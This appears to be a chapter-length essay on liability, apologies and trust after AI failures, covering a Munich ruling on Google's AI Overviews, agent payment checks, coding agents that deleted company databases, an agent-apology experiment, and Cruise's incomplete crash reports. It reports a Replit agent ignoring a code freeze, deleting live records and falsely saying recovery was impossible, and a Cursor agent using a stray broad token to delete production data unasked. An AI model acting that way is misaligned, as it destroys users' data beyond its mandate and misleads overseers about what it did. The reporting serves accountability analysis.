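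### What a Munich court ordered Google to do

The argument that users should have checked came up again in a German case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results. The Munich Regional Court decided the case on 28 May 2026, and the press reported it in June. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the fullest account of the court's reasons.

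In January 2026, searches for a publisher's name returned AI Overviews that described it as known for dubious business practices. The summaries linked the publisher to companies it had no connection to. Their first source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

German courts had long treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the pages they list, and liable only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It reasoned that they present results in Google's own words and structure, and that the ones in this case contained claims found in none of the sources. The publisher could not sue the websites for claims they had never made, so it would have had little legal protection if Google were not responsible.

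Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Rivers had reached a similar conclusion about Air Canada's website. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google kept making the same argument after the ruling.

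Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer himself before he lost money. Checking could not have solved the publisher's problem in the Munich case, because the harm fell on the publisher, which had no control over whether Google's users checked.

Google's handling of the complaint also resembles a failed service recovery. The publishers sent a letter and an email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the emailed complaint and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar summary. Google later told the court that an update to its machine learning had removed the texts and that there was therefore no risk of repetition.

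The court did not accept this. Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements reappeared, and the court thought Google's algorithms might well produce them again. Such an undertaking would have made the company pay if the fix failed, whereas the update message in Pareek and colleagues' experiment carried no penalty.

The order forbids Google to repeat particular false statements about two publishing companies, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and makes it pay 80% of the court costs. This is narrower than the headlines about liability suggest. The order awards the publishers no damages, and people who lose money by acting on a false overview can't rely on it to get that money back.

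The ruling is also provisional, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The court did not decide whether a company might be liable only after someone reports a false AI statement, because the publishers had reported the false statements in this case.

Other German courts have moved in the same direction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a Hamburg ruling that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication and a decision in Hamm, based on unfair-competition law, that may go to the Federal Court of Justice. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for a false overview, but dismissed the claim because this one was not false. Vetrugno concludes that any company that communicates with the public through generative AI is now responsible for what the system says. That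 may be right, but it goes further than an interim order that the defendant plans to appeal.

### Refunds, purchase checks and blocked cards

Companies have also started to decide in advance what happens when an AI makes a mistake with money. Their measures cover very different things.

In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to repay part of its fee for a government report that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Such a refund compensates the client for a defective product but does not cover what anyone might lose by acting on the report, which is the kind of loss the tribunal based Moffatt's damages on. A software company that refunds a subscription after its AI gives harmful advice likewise has to explain why the refund doesn't cover any losses from following that advice.

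American Express is trying to prevent mistaken purchases by AI agents, programs that shop and pay on a customer's behalf. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) describes the company's framework. The system collects the customer's instructions, such as a merchant, a maximum price or a preferred product. Once the customer confirms them, it issues a digital token that records the main limits. The agent uses this token to obtain a payment credential that replaces the real card number. If the customer asked for white Nike trainers and the agent tries to buy Adidas, American Express can block the payment.

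The token also provides evidence in a later dispute, because it shows what the customer authorised. But the system can only compare a purchase with the instructions it has. If those specify only a brand, size and colour, it won't flag badly made trainers that match all three. Begeek's account of the framework mentions no promise to refund purchases that wrongly pass the check before payment. American Express says it has not yet seen disputes rise because of purchases by agents.

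JPMorgan Chase has gone further. It blocks AI agents from shopping with its customers' credit cards when customers have given the agent their card number, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. The payments company Stripe gets agents' purchases through with one-time virtual cards, which merchants say cost them more to accept.

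A block protects customers from an agent's mistakes, but it doesn't show them how often the agent makes them. It works the same way for a reliable agent and a careless one, so customers may rely too little on a reliable one. American Express's check could be more informative if customers saw how often it had stopped a purchase, and why.

When a customer's purchase does go through, the legal protections for an agent's mistakes are "murky", according to *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026).

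### A promise to pay for errors

A deployer could clear this up by promising in advance to cover any loss its AI causes. Users might take such a promise as a sign that the system is reliable, but they might also no longer have a reason to check its answers.

Suppose one shopping agent gets 1% of purchases wrong and another gets 10% wrong, and a wrong purchase costs the customer $50 on average. Covering every loss would cost the first provider 50 cents per purchase and the second $5. If each earns $2 per purchase, only the first can afford to promise full coverage. A customer who knows the average loss and the provider's earnings per purchase can infer that any provider making this promise has an error rate below 4%, since at that rate the payments would use up the whole $2.

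With the better agent and no promise, errors cost the customer an average of 50 cents per purchase, so a quick check that catches them is worth doing if it takes 20 cents' worth of time. Once the provider covers the whole loss, the customer gains nothing by checking. A customer who stops checking may still know that the agent gets one purchase in a hundred wrong.

But the first effect depends on people catching errors, and a guarantee can remove their reason to check. If customers stop checking and claim for only one error in ten, the promise costs the worse provider 50 cents per purchase instead of $5. That provider can then afford to make the same promise as the better one, so customers can no longer use the promise to tell them apart.

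If the deployer covered only part of the loss, customers would still have some incentive to check the chatbot's answers. In this example, checking remains worthwhile as long as the customer bears more than 40% of the loss. But partial cover would leave people like Moffatt paying for a company's mistake, and it would most hurt those least able to afford it. It seems fairer for the deployer to pay in full and do the checking itself, for example by comparing the chatbot's answers with its written policies and contacting customers who got a wrong one. It could also publish how many errors it had found and paid for, to help users judge the chatbot's reliability when a refund would not undo the harm.

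We don't yet know how people would respond to a guarantee of compensation announced in advance. Uber and Via customers and participants in the chatbot experiments received compensation after a failure, without being promised it beforehand. A deployer could test this by telling a random half of its users about a guarantee before they start, planting a few harmless errors, and recording how many each group catches.

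## Coding agents that deleted company databases

A coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software and run commands, can do damage directly, while a chatbot that misstates a refund rule does damage only if somebody acts on its answer. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software by chatting with an AI, deleted a customer's live database. In April 2026, an agent running in Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Both customers got their data back, and both published what the agent wrote when they asked it what had happened.

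### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. He had spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit's agent. Engineers normally keep the production database, which holds live data, separate from the one they use for development. At the time, Replit's apps used a single database for both, so the agent could change live records while it worked on the code. Lemkin had not realised that the database was shared.

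According to SaaStr's account, Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make any changes. The agent still deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. It then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back the deletion.

The agent's claim that the data could not be recovered was false. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that also covered database changes, but the agent had no access to the documentation. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data, as the blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts. A customer who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

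SFist (2025) reports that the agent also described its actions as a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked". Before the deletion, Lemkin had already asked it to write an apology email about earlier problems, and he complained that the email contained lies or half-truths, according to Tom's Hardware.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X on 20 July, two days after Lemkin made the deletion public. He called it "unacceptable" and promised a refund for the trouble and an investigation, as NDTV reports. SaaStr's account mentions neither the refund nor the result of an investigation, but it does list several changes to the product:

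- Replit began separating development databases from production ones, and said it would move existing apps to the new arrangement.
- It improved the restore function and gave the agent access to the documentation that describes it.
- It announced a planning mode, in which a user can discuss changes without the agent making any.

The separation matters most because it works even if the agent ignores instructions again. In attribution theory's terms, Replit removed a lasting cause of the loss. Lemkin's one remaining complaint was that users had no way to enforce a code freeze.

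### PocketOS loses its data for a weekend

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials.

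The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of storage volumes. In nine seconds, one command deleted the production data and the backups stored with it. The newest backup Crane could recover was three months old.

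On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental companies to collect cars, and the companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes from when he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). That figure excludes the two days PocketOS had already waited. Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply.

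*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explained what had gone wrong on the company's side. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route the agent used deleted it at once. Railway also kept separate disaster backups off-site, though the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the older route and delayed the deletion of backups too.

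Abdelwahab regrets several of these details but does not apologise for them, and neither he nor Crane mentions a refund. When the data came back, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*).

### Who could have prevented the loss

Replit made the agent, hosted the database and let the agent access it. Lemkin could have tested his backups or kept a copy elsewhere, but Replit was best placed to prevent the loss. Responsibility for PocketOS's loss was more widely shared.

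| What allowed the loss | Who could have changed it | Response by the end of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A token made for web domains could also delete data | Railway, which set its powers, and PocketOS, which left it in a file | Railway promised to make each token's powers clearer |
| The deletion took effect at once | Railway | 48-hour delay |
| The customer's backups disappeared with the data | Railway, and PocketOS, which had no recent copy elsewhere | Railway delayed the deletion of backups |
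| The agent ran a destructive command nobody had requested | Cursor and Anthropic, and perhaps PocketOS through its settings | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic |

Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, while Railway's Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to a single project or environment. A narrower token would probably have kept the agent away from the production data. But Crane needed a token that could edit domains without being able to delete anything, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token like that. He also concedes that Railway made the broadest token the easiest to create.

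Crane bears some of the responsibility. One commenter in sungkhum's Railway forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, said other customers should be fine as long as they don't leave such a key in a random file. Crane says he would never have stored the key if he had known what it could do. He doesn't say whether PocketOS had allowed the agent to run commands without approval.

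Both customers had relied on written instructions. Lemkin repeated his, and the PocketOS agent had a rule against running destructive commands unless asked. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice to a model, and that the systems the model connects to must enforce them. If an agent obeys a rule 999 times out of 1,000, there is about an even chance that it will break the rule at least once in 700 opportunities. A 48-hour delay limits the harm each time it does.

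Railway may also have had an earlier warning. Around March 2026, in a post titled *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer using the name johanstivenrengifo reported that they had asked Railway's own AI agent to analyse a connection error and that it then deleted the database and the disk that held the data. The post shows no replies, and the customer later marked it as solved. If the report is accurate, it casts doubt on Abdelwahab's assurance that Railway's agent submits every destructive operation for review.

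### How a confession can shift the blame

News reports on these cases often confused the agent, the company that made the tool and the company that hosted the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, names Anthropic as Cursor's operator, and Leib calls Cursor Railway's product. Cursor's maker was Anysphere, although Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* noted that SpaceX might soon buy it. Mallett also wrote that the PocketOS agent apologised, but the text Crane published only lists rules the agent had broken.

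Other headlines use the same framing. In the headline of Nolan's (2025) report on Replit, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, the tool "then apologized". Fadilpašić's (2026) article about a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files has a similar headline, *'I broke something'*.

An agent's confession can draw blame away from companies by describing their design choices as its own failings. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The deletion could reach production because the token the agent had found worked there too. The agent also blamed itself for not reading Railway's documentation on how volumes work, though a confirmation step or a delay would have protected customers even if their agents hadn't read it. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, which suggests a momentary lapse, but the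 shared database was a standing part of the product's design.

This might help a company, because people in Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's experiments reacted less harshly to a brand when an algorithm had made the error. But nobody has measured whether these two confessions changed whom readers blamed. Crane used his agent's confession as evidence against Cursor, arguing that the agent had listed the safeguards that failed. Cooper came closer to using the AI as an excuse when he told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had caused the deletion, although he also acknowledged the missing delay.

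Abdelwahab writes that a next-word predictor will behave like one. If so, the people who decide what its output can delete are responsible for the deletions.

The confession is also weak evidence of what happened. The agent wrote it in response to a question, and a language model can give plausible but false reasons for its actions. Futurism cautions that Crane's story relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis. Railway independently confirmed the command and the token, but the agent's stated reason for the deletion still depends on the confession.

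### Whether a chatbot can apologise

A month before Lemkin lost his database, three philosophers at the University at Albany argued that such apologies are empty. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz, 2025) starts from the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a full, or "categorical", apology. Smith lists twelve features, including that the speaker is responsible for the wrong, accepts the blame and commits to reform and redress. A recorded message apologising for keeping callers on hold has very few of them. Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology does little better, however specific its wording.

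That comparison shows only that chatbots make weak apologies, so Magnus and colleagues add two arguments that chatbots cannot apologise at all. The first, about language, is that apologising is an act performed by speaking, much as an umpire decides a point by calling it, and that it requires a speaker with attitudes about their own conduct. A chatbot produces "I" because its training text is full of people writing "I". Some philosophers think language models may have something like beliefs, but Magnus and colleagues reply that beliefs about the world would not be enough for an apology.

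Anyone who accepts an apology assumes that the offender can take responsibility for the act and intends to behave differently. Magnus and colleagues' second argument is that a chatbot has no intentions and cannot commit to behaving differently. It may even apologise to a user whose complaint is groundless.

Magnus and colleagues accept that users can knowingly pretend a chatbot is making a statement and then check whether it is true, much as people give directions by Orion's belt without believing in a hunter in the sky. They argue that this doesn't work for apologies, because a user who pretends that a chatbot is sorry learns only about an imaginary speaker.

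A system's apologies would be informative, even though nobody was accountable for them, if it apologised more for worse errors and refused to apologise when it had made none. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent made a mistake. If the agent apologises in 95% of cases when it is at fault and 90% when it isn't, an apology raises that estimate only to 51%. If it still apologises in 95% of cases when it is at fault but only 5% when it isn't, the estimate rises to 95%.

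This seems right, and it separates two purposes of an apology. The first is to explain the error, which can help a user find the fault. PocketOS's agent, for example, named an assumption about staging that Crane could check, though an impersonal error report with the same information would have been just as useful. The second is to take responsibility, which doesn't require settling whether software has beliefs. Neither agent could issue a refund, separate the databases or delay deletions, but Replit and Railway could.

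### Agents that apologise to copies of themselves

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents' apologies carry this kind of information, using a game between agents with no customers involved. In each of 8,640 game records, two copies of the same model played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each received 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received none and the other received 10.

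The researchers told the agents how the previous round had ended instead of letting them play it. Each agent then decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and chose its next move. The four models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3.

The agents differed greatly in whether they apologised more when they were at fault. In games where they also saw some earlier history, GPT-5.5 apologised 95 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after its partner had exploited it. The gap was 97 points for Gemini and 14 for Claude. Mistral apologised 11 points more often when it was the victim. A partner could therefore tell who had defected from an apology by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but could learn almost nothing about this from an apology by Mistral.

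The models also differed in how often they cooperated after exploiting a partner and apologising. Gemini cooperated 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 96%, Claude 73% and Mistral 48%. Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it had not apologised, so its apologies gave some indication of its next move. Mistral's apologies could be worthless as a guide to what it would do next. In 30 games with no earlier history, one Mistral agent had exploited the other, both apologised, and both then defected.

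In a second experiment, with 480 of the records, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers games in which the first agent had exploited its partner. All four models apologised in every such game. The last three columns include only the games in which the first agent then took over penalty points.

| Model | Paid compensation | Average payment | Payer cooperated next | Partner cooperated next | Both cooperated |
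|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Mistral always paid, but its partner, another copy of Mistral, almost never cooperated in return. More strangely, both copies of Claude cooperated in only 3 of the 14 games with compensation, compared with 9 of the 16 without it. These numbers are small, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference may be due to chance.

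The broken promises can't be taken as lies, because some agents mixed up the neutral labels for the two moves. One Claude agent proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defecting. The agents also chose for themselves whether to apologise and pay, so the experiment cannot show that either act caused what followed.

The experiment also does not test Ho's theory that an apology is credible only if the apologizer gives something up, as Uber did by spending money on coupons. The experiment's payment changed the penalties shown to the agents but did not affect any later score, and a model loses nothing when its penalty goes up.

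The results still give users of coding agents a reason to ignore an agent's apologies when they estimate the risk of another error, because two models can write similar apologies and then behave very differently. How an agent acts the next time it finds an access token with broad permissions is better evidence, and a developer can test this safely on a copy of the database.

### Whether the customers stayed

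Lemkin wrote after the deletion that he would "never trust @Replit again", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Even after Replit announced its changes, SaaStr advised companies to use tools like Replit for prototypes and keep using traditional methods for business-critical systems. A few months later, SaaStr (2025) reported that Lemkin had built more than ten production apps with Replit and that people had used these apps over 750,000 times. He now described Replit's agent as part of his team.

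This is evidence of reliance as well as stated trust, over months rather than minutes. Lemkin's explanation of the first failure also fits attribution theory. He blamed an app that was too complex to start with and an agent that was too immature, and both causes could be temporary.

Jason Lemkin returned to Replit, but he is only one customer, and his ties to the company are unusual. He described his experience in a talk at Replit, and SaaStr reports that Replit's leaders interviewed him on stage at his 2026 conference. The company also presents him as a success story in *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*. We can't infer from his return what people without such ties did after reading about the deletion.

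Crane changed his mind faster. On Saturday he urged other companies to reconsider using Railway. Once the data was back, he praised its chief executive for stepping in quickly, wrote that he had always loved the service and proposed working together to improve it. That looks a little like the service recovery paradox, though relief at getting the data back would explain it just as well. He told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day, but added, "I thought we were protected". He did not say whether he would keep using Cursor.

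Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by then, so Railway had a strong reason to satisfy him. The rental companies had less influence. They had not chosen Cursor or Railway, and from their point of view, PocketOS had lost their bookings. Crane describes helping them through the weekend but does not say whether any of them left or received compensation.

A toolmaker's revenue is not enough to tell whether its users trust it again. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers who each pay the same subscription. After a widely reported deletion, 3,000 of them leave, but 6,000 new customers join because the market is growing quickly. Revenue rises by 30% despite the departures.

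Revenue also doesn't measure changes in trust among customers who stay. A customer who keeps paying but no longer lets the agent access production data trusts it less than before, and probably judges its reliability more accurately. Another may stay only because moving the company's apps would take months. To tell these customers apart, a toolmaker could follow those who had signed up before the incident and record how many remained a year later, what access they gave the agent, and how often they checked a command before approving it.

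## Cruise: a robotaxi crash and an incomplete account of it

Jer Crane could see at once that his company's data was gone, but when a driverless car hurts somebody, the public and regulators depend on the operator to tell them what happened, because much of the evidence is in its cameras and logs. After a crash in October 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), gave most of them an account that left out the worst part.

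### Two collisions and a 20-foot drag

On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car's software recorded a side impact because, just before the collision, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was out to one side. After a collision, the software works out where the impact happened from the last position it tracked for the object. Exponent's analysis is an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned, published and filed with a California regulator.

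A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car tried to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman either, but that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on. Cruise could therefore truthfully blame the Nissan for the first collision, but the dragging was a failure of its own system.

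### What Cruise told the press and regulators

Early news reports left out the Nissan and blamed the robotaxi. Within minutes, Cruise had a video that proved them wrong, and its leaders spent much of the night trying to correct the story. Shortly after midnight, the press team drafted a statement for reporters saying the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman. Quinn Emanuel found that the team did not yet know this was false.

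At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues on the company's chat system that the car had driven on with the woman underneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where it was discussed. Senior leaders then considered correcting the company's public statement but decided against it. One person recalled the reasoning as "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Press staff kept giving reporters the false account well into the afternoon.

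Cruise planned to show regulators the full video and answer their questions. But its internet connection kept failing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, even though it appeared as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting.

| Who Cruise told | First account, on 3 October | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended before the dragging, and the false line about a complete stop | *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, and Cruise dropped the line on 13 October |
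| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator | A briefing with a faulty video and no mention of the dragging | Cruise sent the full video that day, but left the dragging out of its 1-day and 10-day reports |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues driverless permits | A similar briefing | Cruise supplied the full video ten days later |
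| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides | A phone call that left out the dragging | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October, with a written answer that still left it out |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without interruption | Officials asked about the movement in the same meeting, and Cruise confirmed it |

A full account would have taken little effort. At the last meeting, a city official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. The DMV later said it had learned of the second movement from another agency.

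The laboratory studies of external attribution usually give participants one error with one cause, so they do not capture the problem with how Cruise blamed the Nissan. The crash involved two events, and Cruise used a true explanation of the first to draw attention away from the second. A reader who checked the claim about the Nissan would have found it accurate, and might then have believed the rest of the company's account.

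### A fault in the car and a fault in the company

On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives grounds including that the vehicles were not safe (a competence violation) and that the company had misrepresented safety information (an integrity violation).

To address the safety problem, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems in November and developed an update that it said would have kept the car still after the collision. The update could not resolve the charge of misrepresentation, which made it harder to believe that the update would work.

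Suppose a company's cars are in 1,000 crashes and move dangerously after 50 of them. If the company reports only half of these movements, regulators learn of 25. After a software update, they learn of five. The update may have cut the true number to ten, with half still reported, or there may still be 50, with only one in ten now reported. Regulators can't tell from the reports alone whether the cars became safer, so they need independent evidence or a reason to trust the reporting.

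To repair trust in its reporting, Cruise had to change who wrote and checked the reports. Much of its senior leadership left, including people involved in the briefings. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer approve each crash report, and that Cruise correct reports when it learned more. These changes would address the cause, but outsiders would have to compare Cruise's reports with other evidence over many incidents to confirm that the changes worked.

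Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) covers Cruise's apology, which came almost four months after the crash. The guilty applicant in Kim and colleagues' second experiment kept more trust by apologising, but she did so before the ruling, whereas Cruise apologised after investigators had set out what it had omitted.

Whether anyone at Cruise meant to deceive is disputed. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. The firm argued that Cruise would probably not have sent NHTSA the full video the same day if it had been trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. It also reported some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging, but it did not think this proved intent.

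The firm's finding has limits. The firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge is based on the written crash report, while the law firm's argument relies heavily on the video, but the two conclusions are still hard to reconcile. The admission is stronger evidence against Cruise because it went against the company's interest, although companies also settle charges to avoid a trial.

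### What the omission cost

Cruise's three public penalties were all for how it reported the crash. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that the CPUC fined the company $112,500. Cruise had first offered $75,000. Fortune (2024) had reported that the fine could reach $1.5 million, depending on how the commission read its rules. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty, according to Chapman's *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty* (2024). The criminal case added $500,000 and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

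A full account on 3 October would probably have avoided all three, though it would not have avoided the injured woman's claim, which Cruise reportedly settled for $8 million to $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *A woman was dragged by a self-driving Cruise taxi in San Francisco*, 2024).

The suspension did far more damage than the fines, but it is harder to attribute to the omission. Quinn Emanuel called it the "direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound". Yet the same report quotes a message in which Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the DMV's main concern was the car's failure to recognise a person underneath it, followed by the company's failure to emphasise the second movement. If he was right, the DMV might have suspended Cruise even after a prompt and complete account. Candour would still have given Cruise a better chance of getting its permits back, because the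 company would have had only the technical fault to fix.

### Whether Cruise would have closed anyway

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition, and did not mention the crash. This explanation is plausible given Cruise's finances. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. GM expected the restructuring to reduce spending by more than $1 billion a year, while the public penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly one day of those savings.

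But the crash also contributed to the problems that GM cited. Cruise paused its driverless service in every market, which cut off revenue and slowed its expansion. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that its competitor Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was meanwhile moving into more cities. GM had put up with Cruise's losses for years before the crash. Those losses might well have ended the programme eventually, but the crash and the way it was handled probably brought the decision forward. We can't compare this outcome with what would have happened if Cruise had told the whole story at once.

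GM's decision also says little about users' trust, because an owner can close a service that passengers like if it loses too much money.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has also had crashes and recalls, but regulators' recent findings concern how its cars drive and whether its fixes work, and include no accusation that it hid part of a crash.

In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls on the same day. Stephen Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving, and Waymo announced it while still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer directing a Waymo car was briefly obstructed. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall about two weeks before filing it, according to Claims Journal's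 *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo's crash reports can also be more complete than Cruise's were. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026. An SUV hit a Waymo car head-on in Los Angeles, and the report describes how the impact pushed the Waymo backward into a streetlight. Cruise left this kind of post-crash detail out of its first two reports to NHTSA. However, the SUV had crossed into oncoming traffic, so Waymo had little reason to leave anything out. The public version of the report omits the exact date and street names, which makes it harder for outsiders to match it with other evidence.

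Regulators have been less satisfied with Waymo's fixes. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". In one incident, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. The DMV said such incursions continued despite corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

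Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only to California. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it was the second time that year the company had halted them in the state over safety.

Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The company said it had fully deployed the correction by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the deployment date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

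Pareek and colleagues' experiment did not test this case, in which the same errors continue after an announced fix. Each new failure gives people a reason to discount Waymo's next announcement, even if the company believed every announcement it made. As with the box-picking robot, people may eventually see repeated failures of competence as broken promises.

Waymo's headline safety figures are also not enough to judge how far to trust its cars. CarScoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's comparison with human drivers. If the 95% figure is right, it is a strong reason to ride in a Waymo. But Waymo reported no collisions in the closed-freeway-lane incidents or its school-bus recall, so a crash rate would not include those errors. Schools want to know how often the cars pass their buses, and road workers want to know how often the cars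 enter closed lanes. Rates for those errors would help people calibrate their trust better than another overall comparison would.

Crash rates also don't show how a car behaved in a particular collision. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

### Did the public trust robotaxis less?

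Quinn Emanuel wrote of "a profound loss of public and governmental trust". The suspension is evidence that Cruise lost the government's trust. On public trust, the firm had press coverage, company documents and interviews with employees, but no survey of riders or residents.

The motoring organisation AAA surveys American drivers every year about whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, would trust one or are unsure. The share who said they would be afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, before the crash. It was 66% in early 2024, a few months after the crash, and 61% a year later. The share who said they would trust one was 9% in 2023 and 2024, and 13% in 2025.

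These results show no national fall in trust after the crash. With about a thousand people in each survey, the two-point change between 2023 and 2024 could easily be chance. The large rise in fear came earlier, so Cruise's handling of the crash cannot explain it. But the surveys could have missed a fall in San Francisco, where people shared the streets with Cruise's cars, or one that faded before the next survey.

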